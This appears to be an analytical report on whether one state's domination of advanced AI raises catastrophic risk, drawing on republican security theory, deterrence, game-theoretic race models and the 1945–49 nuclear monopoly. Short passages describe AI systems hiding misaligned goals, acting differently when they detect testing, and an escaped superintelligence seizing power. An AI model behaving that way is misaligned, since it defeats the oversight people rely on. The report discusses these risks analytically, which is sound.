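# Would one power's domination of advanced AI itself raise the risk of catastrophe?

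## The claim, its terms and the worlds to compare

The convergence claim is that avoiding domination by a single power and avoiding catastrophe call for the same policy on advanced artificial intelligence. The debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Some strategists expect that the first state to build such systems will gain power over all the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this as a possible shift from anarchy, a world with no government above the states, to hierarchy.

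Few people would call a world dominated by one power free, but whether it would also be less safe is a separate question. Someone who dislikes domination might still accept it in order to survive, reasoning that a power without competitors would have time to be careful and could stop everyone else from building dangerous machines. If the convergence claim is true, this reasoning fails, because the world would lose its freedom and also be in more danger. If the claim is false, somebody has to decide how much danger to accept in order to stay free.

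In this comparison, catastrophic risk means the chance of human extinction, permanent loss of human control to AI, or deaths on the scale of a great-power nuclear war or worse. Some writers would include lasting tyranny, but that would make the convergence claim true by definition, since domination would count as a catastrophe regardless of its effects. This report therefore leaves it out.

Domination might be dangerous through three mechanisms. First, rivals who fear subjection may resist. They may do so by balancing (arming or allying to keep another state from dominating them) or by preventive attack (using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later). Second, a power that nobody can resist may remove the outside checks on its AI, meaning the people and bodies able to find, publish or stop a developer's error without permission from that developer or its government.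 Third, rulers who answer to nobody may be worse at error correction, which means noticing, reporting, admitting and reversing mistakes.

### Domination, and what resembles it

The concept of domination comes from republican political philosophy. In Philip Pettit's entry *Republicanism* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's life more or less at will and with impunity, even if it never does. A person with a gentle master may escape ill treatment through the master's favor, by luck, or by keeping out of the way, but is still under the master's power. Pettit contrasts this view with the more familiar idea of freedom as non-interference, which counts a person as free if nobody is interfering with them.

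Pettit's most relevant example is the quarrel between Britain and its American colonies, which shows that a democracy can dominate foreigners while its own citizens remain free. Even if the colonists paid only a penny in tax, the government that took it could also take their last one. Even if London meant well, Pettit writes, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". Courts and elections at home constrained the British parliament, by the standards of its day, but they gave a colonist in Boston no recourse against it.

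Scholars still dispute this reading of the republican tradition, as the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, but the argument about AI depends only on the distinction between holding power and using it. Among states, domination is the power to interfere with others at will and without having to answer to them, whether or not the holder uses it. The dominant power, which many writers call a hegemon, is the state or bloc that holds such power over all others. A post by eva b on middle powers describes a modern version of the kindly master in the "Vassal's Wager", where a country too weak to compete in AI allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its ally will respect its sovereignty after winning.

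A state has a lead when it is ahead in AI but cannot yet impose its will on rivals. It has a decisive strategic advantage when its margin is large enough to defeat or disarm every rival without unacceptable losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2014 for advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that people who recommend racing are too quick to treat a lead as a decisive advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three. It also refrained from a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, when it was well ahead. These cases partly reflect how much Americans were willing to sacrifice, so they leave open whether some margin in AI would allow victory with few losses. But they are evidence against assuming that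 any large gap in technology amounts to domination.

Concentrated AI development also doesn't amount to domination. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay that sorts possible endings of the AI transition, includes a story in which the nuclear-armed states move all frontier development into one complex of data centers and inspect each other closely enough to rule out a secret bid for power. None of the participating states dominates the others. But the shared system serves their governments, and unless its rules also protect the remaining countries, the group dominates those countries in place of the single power that might have.

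A joint project differs from domination, then, if its rules bind the strongest member and give outsiders some recourse. Pettit's list of republican safeguards suggests that this would require several bodies sharing authority, limited terms of office, laws that apply to the lawmakers, and decisions backed by reasons that others can challenge. In an AI project, this might mean that no member could order a training run or a deployment alone, and that inspectors could halt the work over a host government's objection. Without a means of enforcement, a treaty would leave power with whichever state had troops nearest the machines.

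Philosophers who apply the republican idea to relations between countries describe similar options. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, argues that individuals can be free from domination only if all nations are equally powerful, so that none can impose its will without penalty, or if all join under a global sovereign that protects the weak from the strong. Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, develops a third option, an order of free peoples each organized in its own state, but allows that a world state might serve the ideal better. A global sovereign is acceptable on republican grounds only if something restrains it too.

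### Anarchy and hierarchy as dangers to security

Pettit's republicanism is a theory of freedom. In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney drew on the same tradition for a theory of safety from violence, which he called republican security theory. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, judged it a masterly contribution to the revival of classical political theory in thinking about world politics. The book's central thesis is that people are insecure under both unrestrained anarchy, where nobody can stop neighbors from attacking one another, and unrestrained hierarchy, where nobody can stop the ruler. Deudney calls the order between these extremes negarchy, in which the parts of a system restrain one another and no part commands the whole. As the destructive capacity of the major states grows, he argues, they need mutual restraints amounting to a sort of global federalism.

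Deudney and Devanshu Singh discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI) in "Bounding Superpowers" (2024), whose subtitle links the problem of controlling ASI to public safety and republican constitutionalism. They write that an ASI "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues quote this line when they argue that people are badly placed to predict whether an ASI could disarm a nuclear deterrent.

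Republican security theory is the main theoretical source for the convergence claim because it holds that the restraints that prevent mastery also prevent mass violence. AI makes both extremes, anarchy and hierarchy, more dangerous. Any of several states may release a system it cannot control under anarchy, while only one can under hierarchy, but then nobody outside that state is in a position to contain the result. An ASI that escaped human control might also take the top of the hierarchy itself, a possibility that earlier republican theorists had no reason to consider and that Rendall and colleagues regard as essential to any analysis.

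The theory does not prove the convergence claim, however, because Deudney rejects both extremes, a lawless scramble and a single master, without ranking them. If those were the only available futures, a reader could accept everything he says about security and still choose the single master. The convergence claim therefore depends on some restrained arrangement being achievable, and on that arrangement being safer than domination after accounting for its own failures.

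### What the argument assumes

The claim also rests on several other premises, including that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against ASI. If he is right, no state will become dominant, and the dangers of its rule are hypothetical. Seeking dominance would still be dangerous, because rivals respond to what they believe, whether or not it is true. Mateusz writes that a failed bid might leave two heavily armed blocs in a nuclear-style standoff, both worse off than before.

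Governments may also fail to recognize that one power is coming to dominate AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that this complacency lowers the chance of preventive war but makes them careless about losing control. Resistance by rivals therefore depends on governments seeing domination coming, whereas the loss of outside checks and weaker error correction would do damage even if nobody had foreseen them.

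The argument also depends on alignment errors being possible and hard to spot. An alignment error is a fault that makes an AI system pursue something other than what its developers intended. Rendall and colleagues explain that testing may miss such errors because training rewards a system for its behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior, so a system may act well in training and differently afterwards. Frontier systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behavior. The size of the danger is uncertain. The same paper cites a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If alignment turns out to be easy, outside checks would matter much less for keeping control of AI, though they would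 still matter for restraining its owners.

Another assumption is that other powers are useful as critics. A foreign laboratory that can expose a flaw in the leader's system can usually build a dangerous system of its own. Rendall and colleagues invoke the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many actors can each take a risky step, the least cautious of them decides for everybody. More independent powers means more people looking for errors but also more places where errors happen. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and probably the most important one on which reasonable supporters and opponents of the convergence claim differ.

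### Three stages, and three alternatives

Arguments about domination often mix dangers from three different periods. The first is the attempt, when one state tries to pull decisively ahead and the others can still stop it. The second is the moment of winning, a short period when that state gains the means to disarm its rivals and must decide how to use those means. The rivals then have their last chance to act, and new AI systems may be taking on military tasks for the first time. The third is the years of settled rule that follow. Resistance matters most in the first two periods. Missing checks and uncorrected mistakes matter most in the third, which is also when the benefits of dominance, such as an end to racing, would arrive.

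A little arithmetic shows why the stages need separate estimates. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe during the attempt, *w* the chance at the moment of winning for a world that has come through the attempt, and *r* the chance in each year of rule. For a bid that runs its full course and is followed by *T* years of rule, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)^*T*.

A yearly risk of 0.2 percent adds up to about 18 percent over a century, so it can matter even beside the risk of a dangerous attempt. A government deciding whether to bid for dominance has to count every term. People already living under a dominant power face only the last term, and might rationally prefer to leave that power in place even if its bid was reckless.

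The risk under dominance also has to be compared with the risk in other worlds. A world is unipolar if it has one power that no other can resist, and multipolar if it has several that can resist one another. Multipolar worlds vary widely, and at least three kinds deserve separate treatment.

| World | Who can resist | What keeps it in place | Main sources of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Nobody can resist the dominant power | A decisive strategic advantage | The fight to win it, then errors that no outsider can stop |
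| Open race | Several powers, for the time being | Nothing durable | Haste, secrecy, fear of falling behind |
| Stable rivalry | Several powers, lastingly | Deterrence | Crises, miscalculation, accidents in any of several programs |
| Negotiated joint control | Members jointly, against any one of them | Inspection and enforceable rules | Cheating, capture by one member, an error that all share |

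An open race is more a transition than a lasting outcome. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* says the period of shifting power cannot last and predicts that it will end in a unipolar world, a multipolar one or existential catastrophe. Stable rivalry could rest on what Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme that Mateusz discusses. Under this scheme, rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage, and the expectation of sabotage discourages the bid. Under negotiated joint control, states give up separate frontier programs or submit them to common rules. Deterrence could come first and hold until the states trust their inspection methods enough to sign a treaty on joint control.

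### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

It is easy to blame domination for risks that belong to any race, and *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is a clear example, though it usefully puts numbers on its guesses. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it attempts a multipolar one. A unipolar attempt has only a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, while a multipolar attempt has a three-in-four chance. Failed unipolar attempts therefore contribute 50 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and failed multipolar ones about 8, for a total of 58 percent.

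On these figures, a bid for dominance is three times as dangerous as the alternative. The essay attributes the danger to corner-cutting on safety and the potential for misuse, but corner-cutting comes from haste, and several states racing at full speed with no winner in sight would cut the same corners. The table has no row for that world; the multipolar stories mostly involve a treaty, a shared project or mutual deterrence. If an open race carried a 60 percent risk, a number chosen only for illustration, racing would account for 35 of the 50 points between the essay's two paths (75 percent against 25), and the pursuit of domination for the other 15. In the other direction, the essay does not count a global nuclear war as an existential catastrophe, so its figures leave out much of the harm that a preventive attack could do.

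Defenders of dominance tend to make a different error by comparing a benevolent dominant power with the worst form of anarchy. Mateusz identifies a premise in the case for racing called the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", which holds that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first to gain a decisive advantage. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to secure military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. That coalition looks very attractive next to a totalitarian victory or an unlimited scramble, but the comparison takes the ruler's character as given. The coalition's superiority would also allow it to stop sharing the benefits, and the government holding that power in its twentieth year may have little in common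 with the one that won it. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, and they see little concern for alignment in the current administration.

A fair estimate would average over all the governments likely to hold such power while it lasts, including the bad ones. Labelling a state benevolent or coercive is a poor shortcut to that estimate. The conference paper *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* warns that calling a powerful state benevolent because others consent to its leadership can hide the coercion behind that consent, and that calling one coercive can hide how much consent it has. Critics of dominance make a similar mistake when they compare a cruel hegemon with a treaty that works perfectly. The shared project described above assumes inspections that leave its members certain nobody is cheating, which is about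 as generous as assuming a hegemon that never abuses its position.

### How large the leads are

Published estimates of the gap between the leading AI powers are rough and soon go out of date. In early 2025, Mateusz took r1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as strong evidence that China was close behind the United States, because it was almost as good as OpenAI's o1, which had come out only weeks earlier. The same post cites the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which put China about six months behind the most advanced American systems, including unreleased ones. The first estimate compares only released models, and a company may hold back its best model for months, so the two aren't directly comparable, and neither measures the gap in October 2026.

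Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, are cautious about measuring the gap. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, tests of its capability are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing, and governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. They note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. They also doubt that the United States and China are in a full race. China's public behavior does not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has loosened its chip export controls, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

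At the ordinary pace of technology, a lead of a few months falls far short of domination, but it could come much closer if AI began to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if it keeps scaling without a collective agreement to slow down. At ten times the usual rate, a state six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equivalent to five years of ordinary progress, if it could turn discoveries into working weapons as fast as it made them. Skeptics doubt that it could, because faster research does not by itself speed up procurement and production.

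## Judging how rivals would act before one power is dominant

A state that is falling behind in AI may fear that the leader will soon be able to dictate to it. It could try to catch up with a crash program, steal or sabotage the leader's work, bomb the leader's data centers, risk a wider war, or accept second place. The danger of a bid for dominance depends largely on which of these options rivals would choose. Most writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but the reasoning would be much the same with the roles reversed.

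### The options open to a rival

A crash program is the least violent way to resist. It appeals most to a state that has the chips, engineers and electricity for it and thinks it can close the gap. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is running one. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely believed. A crash program avoids war for now but adds another hurried project, and hurried projects may neglect safety, judging by formal models of such races.

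Stealing a model costs a rival less than developing one. A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a government could keep such secrets for long, since even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The leader can cut its computers off from outside networks and watch its staff closely, but these measures are expensive and may drive away the best researchers. They also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes a military attack easier.

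A rival could try to slow the leader through sabotage without openly going to war, but it may not work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a national AI program. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) examines why publicly known cyber operations have mostly had less strategic effect than people expected. Sulmeyer thinks AI will increase that effect, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. If he is right, sabotage will become more practical as the race goes on, at least for a rival whose own AI is not far behind.

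Bombing data centers is harder to deny. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Those sites were outside American territory. An attack on the homeland of a nuclear power would be far riskier and would have to be much larger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organization RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival would find bombing more tempting if the leader kept its most important work at one or two sites that it could not quickly replace.

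Governments might stumble into a wider war even if nobody decides that an AI program must be stopped by force. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there turns into a war. They also describe several ways AI could make any crisis worse. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think. A weaker state that is losing ground might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. And if one side has secretly broken into the other's military computers, both may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

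A rival might also accept falling behind, though it could still resist being ruled later. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether China expects an American superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. The answer depends on the size of the gap. Little might change if the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, and China would have little to fear if it always stayed nearly as capable. Acceptance is most likely when the rival expects the gap to stay small, doesn't understand what the technology could do, or believes that any resistance would leave it worse off.

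### The Manhattan Trap

Governments can combine these options, and a country running a crash program will probably be spying as well. Katzke and Futerman argue that some governments will turn to force if the leader's project is as important as its supporters believe. They are criticizing the proposal for an all-out American effort, which gained official backing in 2024 when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They work out what else follows from the assumptions people use to justify racing, without claiming to know whether superintelligence would be decisive.

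One assumption is that ASI will give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, which the paper calls a decisive military advantage. This requires a very fast jump in capability, because otherwise other states would keep up with their own projects or interfere while they still could. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, because the first state would not have a decisive advantage over a rival that could still destroy its cities.

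The other assumption is that governments want above all to survive, act rationally to do so, and understand what ASI could do. Without this assumption, there would be no reason to race, since Washington would not need to fear that Beijing would build ASI first.

But if both assumptions hold, they also apply to China and Russia. An American project that might neutralize their nuclear deterrents would threaten their protection against attack. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because they could not do so afterwards. Katzke and Futerman add that Americans who favor a race have given China and Russia plenty of reason to worry. Dario Amodei's essay on a coalition of democracies, for example, uses the phrase "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

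One objection is that attacking the United States could bring a nuclear response, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might gamble on a limited attack, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The attack would need to destroy only enough to remove the American lead, and the rival might count on the US government's own fear of nuclear war to keep the fighting limited.

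They see three ways in which a state could pursue ASI without a serious risk of great-power war, and they reject each of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what ASI means. But then they are not racing, and the reason for the project disappears.
- It might hide how close it is to success. A project of this size uses so much power, equipment and staff that hiding it is unlikely to work.
- Its rivals might think that they could win the race themselves. In that case the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

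The last of these undercuts a common argument for racing. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and others argue that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe. But according to Katzke and Futerman, a lead big enough for that is also big enough to provoke an attack. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up and the lead is lost, and if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

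A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the ASI it had built. To be able to beat every military and every other AI system at the time, the ASI would probably have to improve extremely quickly, leaving little time to develop methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

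The paper shows that advocates of racing can't assume both a decisive weapon and calm rivals. Its argument that the rivals would attack is less convincing. The three exceptions it allows leave out a government that understands ASI, sees the project and expects to lose, but still doesn't attack because it doubts that an attack would work or fears nuclear war more than American rule. Timing is also a problem, because the advantage is decisive only if capability jumps suddenly, which would give rivals little warning. They would have to risk war based on a forecast before the jump, or respond after it, when they may have only weeks.

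### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. The table uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each cell.

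| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, because even winning a race would risk war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. If the United States got 12 instead of 2 by racing alone, more than the 10 it gets from mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back.

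In the trust dilemma, the United States can expect to do better by holding back than by racing if it thinks the probability that China will hold back is more than 1/9, about 11 percent. If *p* is that probability, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspection were far from perfect. They think inspection is feasible because an ASI project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

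But the low threshold depends on the numbers in the table. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to it, yet the value of that outcome in the table is only one point below that of a mutual race. If it were −100 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 93 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. They could answer that a mutual race would also be a disaster, since it would probably end in war or loss of control, and lowering its value would bring the threshold back down. So the case for restraint is strong if leaders think racing is about as dangerous as losing, but not if they think it is merely expensive.

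An example in the paper shows how a sensible government could decide to build ASI. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards a Chinese ASI as equally bad as losing control, it will build its own. It would hold back if it thought the chance that China would build one was below 10 percent.

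RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the same choice and reaches the less hopeful result given in its title. As RAND describes it, the model weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include dangers that build up for everybody, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The models differ largely in what they assume leaders fear. With the same rival and the same technology, a government is in a trust dilemma if it takes loss of control seriously, but may be in a prisoner's dilemma if it dismisses that risk.

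### What leaders would have to believe before attacking

Beliefs also matter most in RAND's work on preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework for judging when a government might use force over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose final version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports the framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well various forms of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without using force.

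In this account, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and bring decisive military advantages. It is more likely still if they expect the change to come fast and whichever state builds AGI first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

Some arithmetic shows how much these beliefs could matter. Let *q* be the chance, in a leader's opinion, that the rival will subjugate the country if nobody interferes. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would stop the rival's program, and *e* the chance that it would lead to nuclear war. If the leader regards nuclear war and subjugation as equally bad, attacking is the lesser risk when

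*e* < *sq* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*q*).

Suppose an attack has an even chance of success. A skeptic who sees a 20 percent chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the rival would then abuse it, has a *q* of 10 percent and should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 5 percent. A believer who puts those chances at 90 and 80 percent has a *q* of 72 percent and could rationally accept a risk of up to 56 percent. These numbers are invented, and most leaders would probably consider nuclear war worse than subjugation, which lowers the risk that either should accept. But two governments with the same weapons and the same intelligence reports could still reach opposite decisions.

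Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they find that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, by contrast, the state that is behind attacks. A likely reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows that it works and may have new weapons, whereas a state that is behind must act on a prediction and face an opponent at full strength. If this finding is correct, much of the danger comes once a state has won the race and must decide whether to let anyone else catch up. That supports the convergence claim as much as an attack by the weaker side would, because in both cases the bid for dominance leads to the war.

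It is hard to know what leaders believe, but exercises in which officials and experts act out a crisis provide some evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series at RAND in which participants advised the American government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to the first mover wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up in a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games are better at showing what follows from a belief than how common the belief is, because the organizers ask the players to imagine a world where the technology is real.

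Outside the exercises, fewer leaders seem convinced. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This could change. American legislators met privately with U.S. Cyber Command and two Pentagon research and technology offices before a hearing on advanced AI in March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, concludes that uncertainty about what AGI will bring might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from running great risks over a danger they can't see clearly.

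### Reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would strike

Rendall and colleagues are also skeptical, partly because they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from writing software, which hurts nobody at the time. Countries have bombed the nuclear facilities of weaker enemies, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but Iraq could not reply with nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's best systems were in an intelligence explosion, with each generation of AI quickly building a better one.

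In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that an ASI would provide a decisive advantage. To disarm a nuclear power, it would have to find and destroy that country's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that let nothing through. Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate both. He also questions how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being unlikely. Nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be real.

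Fearon's argument is reassuring about how a race would end, since a state with a secure deterrent never has to submit. But during the race, even unjustified fears of a first strike can make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. According to a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, countries that fear losing their nuclear deterrent will probably adopt high-risk strategies to preserve it. The obvious ones are to build more warheads and keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. Both increase the chance of accidental nuclear war, even if nobody attacks a rival's data centers.

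### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, which discouraged nuclear war. They argue that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence faces a threat to its survival whether or not the rival can control it. Losing control would endanger everybody, while a rival that kept control may be as far ahead of other countries as the conquistadors were of the Aztecs. The state will therefore try to stop the project, beginning with covert operations that spoil training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centers.

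A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it and believes it will be carried out, and critics say MAIM fails on both counts. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised these objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since restated them. AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack, and no government is likely to have good enough intelligence about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. A threat of physical attack is also hard to believe because there are so many targets. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking, so MAIM gives states a reason to develop it quickly and in secret. The result might be, in words Mazarr quotes, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other with near-paranoid attention.

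Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney share these doubts in their 2025 post, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, which Rendall and colleagues cite for the view that a nuclear power is unlikely to go to war over a rival's AI program. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead looks for the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

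Hendrycks and his co-authors answer the charge of instability by arguing that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. Rivals can sabotage each other's projects today, and pointing out the danger won't take that ability away. The objection about hundreds of targets also has less force against covert operations than against bombing. A saboteur that can keep ruining the one training run that matters doesn't need to destroy a country's whole AI industry, and Sulmeyer's forecast suggests that AI will make this kind of sabotage easier. The missing threshold is a more serious problem. States could agree on one, such as a limit on the size of training runs or on the use of AI to design its successors, but they would need inspectors to check compliance, and the limit and inspections together would amount to most of a treaty.

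Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable. He argues that peace lasted in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides must be ready to strike first. He also thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong future, because he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment that offers total mastery. He prefers a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the powers promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence, keep up with each other's progress, and protect their data centers and societies against harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar policy that combines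 a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

In the arithmetic above, spreading and hardening data centers lowers *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds. If *s* falls from 50 to 10 percent, the believer's tolerance for nuclear risk drops from 56 to about 20 percent. But the same protection would also make a bid for dominance safer for the state making it, because under MAIM the leader's vulnerability to attack is what discourages the bid. Resilience therefore helps preserve a balance only if the rivals are resilient too, above all in their ability to retaliate. A government that hardens its own facilities while developing ways to neutralize its rival's missiles is preparing to dominate.

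### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The closest historical parallel is the period between July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During those four years only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union understood the power this gave its rival. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, the United States had a chance to attack to preserve its monopoly.

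Some Americans favored using force to stop rivals from building atomic weapons. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make them before that country became a threat. The idea also had supporters outside the military. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who is better remembered for his pacifism. They also note that Americans later considered stopping China from getting the bomb.

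President Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union did not accept the terms offered. The policy paper NSC 68 gave the clearest official rejection of preventive war in April 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended. It said that Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender and would leave them able to overrun much of Europe and Asia. The Harmon report, a 1949 military review, had similarly estimated that the planned air attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not in itself bring about surrender.

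The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly with a crash program and theft. In August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a special committee that turned a small wartime project into a national priority. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. The Soviets tested it in 1949, about four years before the CIA's most probable date of mid-1953. Moscow also defied Washington while the monopoly lasted. In 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and Washington supplied the city by air rather than use the bomb.

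These four years are evidence that an advantage that looks decisive does not automatically lead to war. A government can know that its monopoly is temporary, hear generals argue for using it, and still decline. The episode also supports Katzke and Futerman on spying, because the Soviet Union used stolen designs to catch up despite American secrecy. And it suggests that a leading country may badly overestimate how long it will stay ahead, which would tend to make it less inclined to attack and more surprised when a rival catches up.

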